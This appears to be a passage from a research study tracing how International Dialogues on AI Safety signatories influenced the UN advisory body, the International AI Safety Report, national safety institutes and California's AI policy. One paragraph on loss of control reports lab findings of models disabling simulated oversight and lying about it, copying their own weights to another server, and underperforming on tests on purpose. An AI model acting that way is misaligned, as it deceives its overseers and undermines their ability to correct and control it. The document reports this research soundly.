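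The members wrote their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in under two months and published it in December 2023. They then consulted more than 2,000 people over five months and wrote the final report in under three months. The United Nations presented it to the press on 19 September 2024.

In the interim report, the members listed seven functions that international institutions should perform, such as assessing where AI is heading, aligning standards, widening access to computing power, and monitoring risks. In the final report, they recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

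Neither list includes the most distinctive IDAIS demands: compulsory registration of powerful models, a minimum share of research budgets for safety, and the immediate shutdown of systems that cross a red line. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 had the best chance of being adopted, since Zeng signed that statement while the body was still consulting, but the members did not recommend them. The Venice statement came too late to influence the final report, as the scientists met on 5–8 September and the report came out eleven days after they finished.

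The texts are closer on general points. In October 2023 the IDAIS signatories wanted governments to track AI incidents and create an international process for coordination. Two months later, in its interim report, the UN body proposed international reporting of incidents and coordinated responses to emergencies. Zeng could have brought these ideas from Ditchley Park, but governments have long had such arrangements for aviation accidents and epidemics, and a committee that included nine public officials probably did not need the dialogue to think of them. Emergency preparedness became a main demand of IDAIS only at Venice, nine months after the interim report, so if Zeng carried that idea between the two groups, he may have taken it from the UN body to the dialogue.

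The IDAIS signatories mostly wrote about what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, while the UN members wrote more about who takes part in governing AI and how poorer countries can benefit from it. In their final report, the UN members counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. They came closest to the IDAIS position when they wrote that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce rules if the risks became more acute, but they decided against an international AI agency for the time being.

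Zeng does not seem to have published an account of his part in this work. The members presented the final report as a majority consensus that nobody had to endorse in full, so he may have argued for red lines and lost. Without drafts or minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether he raised them.

The dialogues did gain a credential from Zeng's seat. CHAI's press release lists only his academic titles, but the later signatory list in FAR AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* adds his UN membership, just as it lists Bengio with an office he took up later.

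### Where the scientific panel came from

The body's best-known proposal was an independent international panel of scientists, who would report every year on the capabilities, opportunities and risks of AI. The IDAIS signatories did not ask for such a panel in October 2023, although it is the recommendation that a scientist might most plausibly have brought from a dialogue among scientists. They wanted a coordination process between governments and a network of institutions for safety research.

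The idea was already well known outside the dialogues. In 2018, France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Their plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group of countries and experts, in 2020. In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, and he named the IPCC as one possible model, along with the UN's agencies for nuclear energy and civil aviation. He described the advisory body as a first step.

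Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, is more likely than Zeng to have brought the idea to the UN body. In August 2023, he and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman published an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* proposing a scientific body modelled on the IPCC. Bremmer joined the UN body two months later. His influence is also uncertain, because Guterres had mentioned the same model before the article appeared.

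In his speech to the Security Council, Zeng had also suggested that it consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security. He thought the experts could agree more easily because they would study near-term and long-term problems scientifically. The panel depends on a similar hope that scientists can agree on questions that divide diplomats. But Zeng's group would have served the Council's 15 members on security, and the UN body did not recommend it.

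In the interim report, the members cited the IPCC as a precedent and suggested assessments by independent experts, perhaps every six months. Diplomats were then negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and Guterres had said at the body's launch that its advice would feed into their talks. Their first draft, in April 2024, included a scientific panel on AI, five months before the body's final report. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026.

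## Yoshua Bengio and the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

On 2 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended, the UK government announced that Yoshua Bengio would chair an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio had helped convene the first IDAIS meeting two weeks earlier. As chair, he could choose the writers and settle the wording, so he had far more control over the report than Zeng had over the UN advisory body's documents.

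Bengio was already advising the British government on AI when he arrived at Ditchley Park for the dialogue. As with Zeng, the dialogue and his official appointment came close together, but that does not show that one led to the other.

### Bengio's posts

Bengio has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993 and founded Mila, a Montreal AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2023 he became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI. In March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May he signed the extinction statement. In July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell.

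By then he had been advising governments for four years.

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Member of Canada's Advisory Council on AI |
| 2020 | Co-chair of the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI |
| August 2023 | Member of the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board |
| September 2023 | Member of the advisory board of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | Chair of the Report |
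| September 2024 | Chair of the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI |
| March 2025 | Chair of Canada's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group |

Bengio belonged to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of seven eminent scientists who advise Guterres on new technologies, but not to the 39-member body that Zeng joined. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer kinds of AI, and in 2026 he became a co-chair of the UN scientific panel.

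Four of these posts came before the first dialogue, as the prior-standing explanation predicts. The most important was with the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in June 2023 as an in-house team of experts on advanced AI and turned into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The institute supplied most of the Report's staff, so Bengio knew the people who would run the project before anyone offered him the chair.

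### How the UK came to commission the Report

The idea of a scientific assessment of AI did not come from the dialogue either. In August, Mustafa Suleyman had proposed an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel. He repeated the proposal in the *Financial Times* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, on 19 October, while the scientists were still at Ditchley Park. A week later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that he would ask the summit to set up a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries attending, to report on the state of AI science.

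The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models. The UK government's announcement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the report to summarising existing research on the models' risks and capabilities, without recommending policy. Ministers told the UK Parliament that every country present had welcomed the initiative.

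The official statements don't make clear who chose Bengio as the report's chair. In a press release on the summit's last day, the UK government presented his leadership as agreed by the countries. The summit chair's statement of the same day attributes the choice to the UK as host. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, later referred to "when I commissioned Professor Bengio", in remarks that DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* reproduced. Most likely, the other countries backed the project and Donelan's department picked Bengio.

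The government justified its choice by Bengio's reputation. Officials called him the "Godfather of AI", and another release from the UK government (2023) stressed his Turing Award and how often other researchers had cited him. The chair's statement mentions his seat on the UN board. None of these documents gives the dialogue as a reason. But the government had invited China to its summit against the wishes of some of its own politicians, so it must have welcomed a chair who had just spent three days with senior Chinese scientists.

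Bengio's reputation alone does not explain why he was chosen, since LeCun has the same award. But LeCun has dismissed warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and Sunak had given such warnings as a reason for holding the summit. In September, Sunak's officials had named misuse and loss of control as two kinds of risk for it to discuss. Like Kennedy with Wiesner and Teller, the government could choose between eminent scientists, and it chose the one who shared its concern.

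### Who can change the text

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024 in the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, well-known researchers who comment on drafts and guide the writers.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one member, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, joined after the first list came out. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. Its members are less independent of their governments than the word "expert" may suggest. For the 2025 edition, about half of the 30 countries sent someone from a ministry or public agency, while China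 sent Zeng, an academic.

A secretariat at the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) and Mila helps Bengio recruit writers, gathers the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition of May 2024 to avoid conflicts of interest, then asked companies and civil society groups for evidence. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. For the 2026 edition, OpenAI joined the company reviewers and Zhipu dropped out, leaving no Chinese company among them.

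Suppose a panel member thinks a draft exaggerates the danger of AI-assisted hacking. She sends her objection to the secretariat, which passes it to the writers with everyone else's comments. If they keep the passage, she can raise it at a panel meeting, where Bengio looks for wording that everyone can accept. If he finds none, he decides. Neither she nor her minister can delete the passage, but when the near-final draft is circulated, she can ask for a footnote or appendix entry recording her disagreement.

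Bengio's report differs from those of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, mainly in that no government has to accept its findings. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* gives the IPCC's good practice as an inspiration for the report's rules. At the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line, which binds governments to the findings, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. Bengio's team produced its interim edition in six months.

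The British government has more influence over the report than the rules suggest, because it chose the chair, owns the copyright and supplies most of the secretariat. Bengio wrote in the foreword that it had been important to him for the government to grant the scientists complete independence. No panel member has publicly accused British officials of changing the text. The UK government (2025) said early that year that it would keep running the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home, with Bengio as chair for another year. He was still chair when the next edition came out in February 2026.

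The chair can also speak in his own name. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of any earlier system. In a signed note in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear the advance in mind when reading its risk assessments. He admitted that he was among the experts who had thought one of the results out of reach until shortly before.

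### IDAIS signatories among the contributors

The figures below show how many of the Report's contributors in each role had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. They come from comparing the Report's contributor pages with the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and those published by FAR AI. The lists differ on whether Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang signed in Venice, but both signed other statements, so the totals are the same.

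| Role | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio | Bengio |
| Expert panel | Zeng (1 of 33) | Members not named in the edition itself |
| Writers, including lead writers | Seger (1 of 30) | Seger (1 of 33) |
| Senior advisers | Felten, Hinton, Russell, Song, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (6 of 32) | Hinton, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (4 of 24) |
| Secretariat | Prud'homme (1 of 10) | Prud'homme (1 of 14) |

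Nine of the 96 experts in the 2025 edition had signed an IDAIS statement. Counting Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, brings the number to ten, though the official total of 96 leaves out the secretariat. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. Elizabeth Seger works on digital policy at Demos, a British think tank.

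Felten and Song had left by the 2026 edition, so it lists only six signatories among its chair, writers and senior advisers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Zeng would be the seventh if he stayed on the panel. He was still China's nominee in July 2025, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. At least four signatories also commented as informal reviewers, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety.

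In 2025 the signatories made up a tenth of the experts but almost a fifth of the senior advisers. Apart from Bengio, Seger was the only signatory among the writers. If the dialogues helped recruit people for the Report, they brought in well-known advisers but hardly any writers.

Most of these advisers were already working with Bengio before the dialogue. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper on the dangers of advanced AI with Bengio as first author, was published in October 2023, within days of the Ditchley Park meeting and just before the Bletchley summit. Hinton, Yao, Song, Zhang and Russell, five of the six senior advisers in the table, were among its 24 authors. The last author was Sören Mindermann, who became the Report's scientific lead and has signed no IDAIS statement. A group that size, spread across several countries, could hardly have written and agreed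 on a paper in the few days after the dialogue, so most of it must have formed earlier.

Nine of the 24 authors, including Bengio, have signed an IDAIS statement. The paper, the dialogues and the Report drew on one circle of colleagues, with Bengio near its centre, and he could have filled the same advisory seats with people he already knew. Felten, who was not an author, is the only senior adviser whose known link to Bengio's safety work in 2023 is the dialogue, but as a former White House official and professor of computer science, he hardly needed an introduction.

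Hinton and Seger come closest to the order of events that the ideas explanation predicts. Seger signed an IDAIS statement in 2023 and Hinton signed one in March 2024, and neither appears in the interim edition of May 2024. But Hinton had known Bengio for decades and shared the Turing Award with him. Seger had written about AI governance at a research centre in Oxford, and the 2025 edition lists her as a "generalist writer", a job for someone who can make technical chapters readable. The dialogue may have helped her get that job, but so may her publications.

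### Loss of control in the Report and in the dialogue statements

The dialogues could still have influenced what the contributors wrote. The best place to look for this influence is the treatment of loss of control, the possibility that AI systems could operate outside anyone's control, with no practical way to regain it. This was a central worry in every IDAIS statement. Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* takes its title from the Venice statement, which warned of catastrophe from either cause.

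The Report may not recommend policy, which removes most of the evidence a comparison would normally use. Its writers could not have repeated the demands that AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* records from the first meeting, such as compulsory registration. Bengio went further at that meeting, where, according to CHAI, he called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems. The Report could not have included that call even if every contributor had agreed with it, so its absence doesn't show whether he tried to carry it over.

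In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories stated that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety and control efforts. Seven months later, the Report organised its section on loss of control around the same two ideas. It argued that loss of control would require three things together: systems capable enough to escape control, a propensity to use those capabilities in harmful ways, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

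The International AI Safety Report reviewed much of the same evidence and reached a more cautious conclusion. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then lied about it. In one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server. Some models deliberately did badly on tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. But the report added that models showing such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that agents at the time could not work reliably on long tasks. It judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and noted that experts disagree about whether such scenarios are plausible.

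Bengio signed the IDAIS statement, whose signatories wanted to persuade governments, and chaired the Report, which had to describe a dispute fairly. The rules require the Report to acknowledge disagreement, and the edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent even the chair's views.

The shared vocabulary is weak evidence that anything passed from one to the other, because it comes from earlier research that several of the participants had read or written before they first met at Ditchley Park. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper led by a team at Google DeepMind and co-authored by Bengio, distinguished a model's dangerous capabilities from its propensity to use them. It listed deception, persuasion, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test) and self-replication (the ability to spread to other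 computers) among those capabilities. All four appear in the Report's table of capabilities relevant to loss of control, and deception and self-replication are also among the Beijing red lines of March 2024.

The closest match in wording is on systems that are safe by design, which the Shanghai signatories had asked for. Among possible remedies, the 2026 edition mentions separating an AI system's ability to predict from its ability to act, to create systems that are "trustworthy by design" and could help to oversee others. Bengio is developing this approach at LawZero. He signed the Shanghai statement, contributed to the Report and had proposed this version of the idea himself, so he is its most likely source in the Report. The idea takes up only a few lines in a long section, among remedies from other researchers, and a reader who did not know about LawZero would miss the connection.

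Bengio also made recommendations outside the Report. The October 2023 paper demanded that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as did the first IDAIS statement. Because the paper came out within days of the dialogue, Bengio and his co-authors had probably settled on the figure beforehand, and he or a colleague probably took it to Ditchley Park. The demand was one of the few distinctive enough to help trace the dialogue's influence, but the paper weakens it as evidence, because any official who adopted it may have read the paper and never heard of the dialogue. A revised version appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024, the same month as the interim Report, which made no policy recommendations. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* promoted the revised version and listed its writers' distinctions.

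The EU's code of practice gave him a more direct way to influence rules. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, and its working groups wrote the requirements after consulting companies, academics and civil society. Bengio's group covered technical measures to reduce the most serious risks. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, the Report's lead writer, who has signed no IDAIS statement. The final version, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among four risks that the makers of the most powerful models must assess. This requirement is closer to the dialogues' aims than anything in the Report. But the AI Act already mentioned problems of control, and the European Commission decided whether the code was adequate.

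### The Bletchley mandate and the chair's choices

The Report's emphasis came at least partly from its mandate, which would have required any chair to discuss loss of control. The commission of November 2023 covered only the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. The day before, the countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which listed misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as risks that arise at the frontier. The British government had put loss of control on the summit's agenda in September, before the first dialogue, though Bengio was already one of its advisers by then.

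Bengio had wide discretion within that mandate, and he first used it to broaden the subject. The interim edition covers all general-purpose AI, or systems that can do many kinds of task. It has sections on bias, jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment, which a strict reading of the commission would have left out. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) credited the expert panel with shaping the scope at the start, so the governments' nominees may have asked for some of the additions. He also promised more on the environment and on countries' unequal access to AI.

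In 2026 Bengio narrowed the report's scope again, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as separate subjects. He and his colleagues justify this by the wording of the Bletchley Declaration and by pointing to the UN scientific panel, which can cover broader concerns.

Going by the contents pages, loss of control took up about 3 of 27 pages on risks in the interim edition, 10 of 96 in 2025, and 8 of 52 in 2026. Its share rose from around a tenth to around a seventh, even though the section became shorter, because the 2026 report cut other subjects more. If Bengio had been determined to use his position as chair to push his own greatest fear, he would probably have given it more than 8 pages. Most of the risk chapter still covers fraud, manipulation, hacking, weapons, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy.

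### Dissents and critics

The only recorded dissent came from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel, in an appendix to the interim edition. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and feared that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would make the Report less useful to policymakers. In a second entry he asked for more on how AI affects education, public information and democracy, and on assessing its effects on human rights before release. He also wanted the Report to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical solutions.

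Bengio answered the first complaint in part. The opening pages of the 2025 edition include a reminder that most applications of AI help people most of the time, and an explanation of why the Report still concentrates on risk. The second complaint had less effect. The 2025 edition kept the section on bias, but the narrower 2026 edition moved away from the social and legal questions that Seoighe had raised. The contents pages of the two later editions list no section on differing views. Perhaps the writers satisfied the panel, or perhaps its members saw little point in adding a note that would not change the Report.

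The fullest criticism came from a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) called the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but they also listed its limitations. The report ignored systems such as facial recognition that already affect many people, and it concentrated on risks although many countries care at least as much about benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The UK had written the procedures alone and given the chair full editorial control. The report's writers had no access to secret or commercially sensitive data.

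Of these critics, Kwan Yee Ng was one of the Report's writers, Scott Singer became one for 2026, Robert Trager had signed the Beijing statement, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh would sign in Shanghai. Their familiarity with the project makes the complaint about procedure more credible. The British government later described the rules as agreed by Bengio and the panel. Both accounts may be true, since the UK published the rules on the day it announced the panel, so members could accept them afterwards but can have had little part in writing them.

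Almost all of the 30 writers listed in 2025 worked in North America or Europe, so the diversity that Pouget and colleagues praised was only partial. Ng's employer, Concordia AI, is in Beijing, and Leila Khalatbari was at a university in Hong Kong, but none of the writers worked for an institution in Africa, South America or India. The senior advisers and panel were more varied, though they had less say over the text.

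The contributors' opinions were more mixed. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was a writer, and their book *AI Snake Oil* is sceptical of predictions about powerful AI. Deborah Raji, another writer for the first two editions, is known for work on the harm that existing systems do. LeCun is not on any of the lists. The rules let Bengio appoint the writers and senior advisers, so a critic could still say that he chose his own sceptics.

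Carnegie's group did not want governments to take over and proposed two reports instead. The UN would produce a broad one with its member states, and independent scientists would produce a fast, narrow one on advanced AI. The group suggested the OECD, the network of safety institutes or the International Science Council as hosts for the second report. The 2026 edition fits this division closely, although the British government still runs the secretariat. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" and did not name those he had consulted.

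### Governments and the 2026 edition

The governments' influence is easier to see in the Report's timing than in its content. The interim edition came out just before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second in February 2026, two weeks before the summit in India. Each time, a minister from the host country wrote a foreword alongside a British minister. French and Indian ministers, who spoke more of opportunity and inclusion than Sunak had, could therefore associate themselves with the Report without agreeing with its chapters.

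China was among the 29 countries that nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition. Australia had no nominee in July 2025 but later nominated Liming Zhu of its national science agency, according to its government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nomination is a limited kind of support because, according to the contributor page, the panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any particular policy or approach to regulation.

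The United States was missing from the panel, although an official from its Commerce Department had sat on it for both earlier editions and a lawyer from the same department was still listed in July 2025. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The department gave no public explanation. Officials may have objected to the text, or they may have wanted less to do with international bodies; the US had also left the World Health Organization in January.

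The withdrawal gave Washington no control over the wording, and Americans still took part in the work. Nine of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition were at American universities or research institutes, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed that edition.

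## National AI safety institutes and government panels outside China, 2023 to 2026

The British institute that supplied most of the Report's staff was the first of its kind. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The head of such an institute could do more with a dialogue's proposals than Zeng could on an advisory body.

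Kwok-Yan Lam was the only head of an AI safety institute outside China to sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. He signed in Beijing in March 2024, and two months later the research centre he ran in Singapore became the country's AI safety institute. He took part in the dialogue before he held the post, as the ideas explanation predicts, but the centre was nearly two years old when it became the institute, and Lam had been its intended head from the start.

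### Kwok-Yan Lam and Singapore

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre began as a data project that had little to do with dangerous AI. The communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced it on 1 June 2022, 16 months before the scientists met at Ditchley Park. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) gives the centre's budget as S$50 million, from the National Research Foundation and IMDA, the government agency for the digital industry. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) would host the centre, whose researchers were to work on ways to analyse data without exposing private information and to check that AI systems perform as expected. Biometric Update's *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center* repeated a report in *The Straits Times* that Lam, an associate vice-president of NTU, would probably be the first executive director.

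Lam was an obvious candidate for the post. After a Cambridge doctorate in 1990, he specialised in computer security, founded several companies and directed two other NTU research centres, one of them on privacy-protecting technologies. He also consulted part-time for Interpol and wrote a technical report for a Singapore ministry. SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a professor at Tsinghua from 2002 to 2010. Andrew Yao, one of the conveners of IDAIS, moved there in 2004, so Lam may have known him for almost 20 years before the Beijing meeting. That could help to explain why Lam was invited, but not why he was given the post.

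The date of the institute's creation was tied to the AI summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* already counted Singapore among the countries that had one, but NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the designation to 22 May. Singapore had therefore settled the matter with its partners before it told the public. It had also been working with Britain on AI since before the first dialogue, under a memorandum of June 2023. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, cites that memorandum as the basis for a later agreement between the two countries' institutes.

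The government would almost certainly have chosen the centre even if Lam had not gone to Beijing that March. It was a national centre, IMDA was already funding it, and its tasks already included testing AI. The designation gave Lam a second title but no new office. IDAIS prints that title beside his name on the Beijing list, although he did not have it when he signed, so a reader could easily conclude that Singapore had sent the head of its safety institute to Beijing.

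Lam could still have brought ideas home, but the institute's programme shows little sign of it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes tests of how models behave in different languages and cultures, a study with the Korean institute of whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks, and research on emotional dependence on AI. None of this comes from the Beijing red lines. Singapore is multilingual and uses AI far more than it builds it, so IMDA, which is responsible for baseline policy, would probably have chosen a similar programme under any director.

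The other Singaporean signatory, Ong Chen Hui, was a government official when she signed the unofficial Venice statement in September 2024. She was already responsible for AI, data and trust technologies at IMDA when Liew interviewed her for *Dr Ong Chen Hui, Cluster Director, Biztech Group* (2021). According to SCAI's *Chen Hui ONG* (2025), she started the programme that became the Digital Trust Centre. The professor who ran the centre also signed the statement.

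Ong's signature makes the distinction between track II and track 1.5 less clear. It also makes it quite likely that influence ran the other way, from the institute to the dialogue. IDAIS lists AI safety institutes among the session topics at Venice, and by then Ong and Lam had spent about three months turning a research centre into one. They could offer practical experience to the scientists, most of whom had never worked in such a body.

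Singapore benefits from these meetings regardless of what its delegates learn. It is a useful guest because it is on good terms with both the United States and China, and it also hosts its own meetings. Singapore AISI lists Ong, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and Kim Myuhng Joo of the Korean institute among the contributors to the 2026 scientific exchange.

### Who runs the other institutes

The table covers people who have led one of these bodies or its scientific work and compares them with the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. It leaves out advisers such as Bengio.

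| Body | Leaders and senior scientists | Where they came from | Signed an IDAIS statement, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Ian Hogarth (chair); Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont and Henry de Zoete (successive directors); Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield, Yarin Gal and Jade Leung (research and technology) | Technology investment; civil service, GCHQ and government advice; Google DeepMind, Oxford and OpenAI | None |
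| US institute | Elizabeth Kelly (director); Elham Tabassi (chief technology officer); Paul Christiano (head of AI safety) | White House; federal standards agency; Alignment Research Center | None |
| Canadian institute | Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot (co-directors of its research programme) | Universities of Montreal and Toronto | None |
| Japanese institute | Akiko Murakami (director) | IBM and the insurer Sompo Japan | None |
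| Korean institute | Kim Myuhng Joo (director) | Seoul Women's University | None |
| EU AI Office | Lucilla Sioli (director) | European Commission | None |
| Singaporean institute | Kwok-Yan Lam (director) | Nanyang Technological University | Lam (Beijing, Venice) |

Lam is the only match among 17 people. Besides Khareghani, formerly of the UK Government Office for AI, at least two other signatories have worked close to these bodies without running them. Sebastian Hallensleben, a Venice signatory, has chaired the committee that drafts European technical standards on AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Karine Perset, who signed in 2023, worked on AI policy at the OECD.

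The institutes needed people who could test models, and the best candidates worked at the companies that build models or in the small groups that had already begun to test them. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions, and had helped develop the training method, based on human ratings of a model's answers, that made chatbots usable. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the center's evaluation team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. When the US institute hired Christiano in April 2024, he had already overseen the kind of test that the Beijing signatories had called for a month earlier.

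Irving's career was similar. He had led a team at Google DeepMind that studied how people can supervise systems that are better than they are at a task, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth 2024), a progress report that announced his appointment. Before that he worked at OpenAI. In 2018 he and Christiano wrote *AI safety via debate* with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge could see the flaws in each. The senior scientists of the first two institutes were therefore old colleagues, and their concern about losing control of AI dated back to a company research group five years before the first IDAIS meeting.

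This was a different circle from Bengio's, although the two overlapped. The dialogues mostly attract senior professors, heads of laboratories and retired officials, while the institutes wanted younger people to write code full-time. Hogarth had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has since reported more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) begins with four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. A dean at Tsinghua or Berkeley would have had to give up a great deal to do this work, and might not have been good at it.

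Directors came from yet another pool. Governments wanted people who knew how to run something in a ministry, and usually looked for them in or near government. Kelly had worked on economic policy and AI in the Biden White House, Ilott was a civil servant, and Sioli had spent many years at the Commission. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that Britain and the US built new organisations, while Canada, France and India joined up existing ones. Japan and Korea placed their institutes inside public agencies. A government that builds on existing organisations can often find a director in or near them, without looking abroad.

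Contacts with China may have ruled out some signatories, as Guest and colleagues feared might happen to Americans. That could have mattered in Washington, where a candidate for a federal job on AI and national security would face questions about signing a joint statement with Chinese scientists. But it can't explain the appointments in Japan, Korea or the EU, which look like ordinary choices from local universities, firms and offices. The simplest explanation is that fame helps people get onto advisory boards much more than it helps them get staff jobs.

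### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the California working group

The closest American case involves a state panel. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, signed the Venice statement in early September 2024. On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The same day he announced that three experts would help the state find a better approach: Cuéllar, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Jennifer Chayes, who heads the computing college at Berkeley.

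The gap was only three weeks, but Cuéllar was already well known in Sacramento. He had taught law at Stanford and worked on regulation in the Obama White House before serving on the California Supreme Court from 2015 to 2021, and IDAIS lists him as a former justice of that court. Newsom had just disappointed a large majority of the state legislature, and a retired judge who understood regulation was useful to him. Li and Chayes, who held the other two places, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

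Newsom could also have chosen signatories who knew far more about AI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had all publicly supported SB 1047. He picked none of them but did pick Li, who had argued against the bill. This is roughly what one would expect if the appointments served the governor, who wanted advice that would justify the veto and still lead to a law.

The panel published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. Its members recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect outside researchers who test models and employees who report dangers, and that the state set up a system for reporting incidents. They also wrote that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft. Dawn Song, who had signed statements at Ditchley Park and Beijing, contributed to the report,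 and Scott Singer, who worked under Cuéllar at Carnegie, was one of its lead writers.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who had sponsored SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he added provisions, saying they were based on the panel's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. Wiener's July version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature passed the bill without them.

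The Venice meeting's influence on the report is much harder to trace. The plans that California now requires sound like the "safety assurance frameworks" that the Venice signatories called for, but 16 companies had already promised at Seoul, in May 2024, to define the level at which a model's risks would become unmanageable, and several had published such plans. SB 1047 also included incident reporting before Cuéllar went to Venice. The most distinctive Venice proposals, international agreements on AI emergencies and research into ways of verifying other countries' promises, were of little use to a state government. Cuéllar may have returned from Venice more worried about extreme risks, or better informed about them, but everything in the law could have been written without the dialogue.

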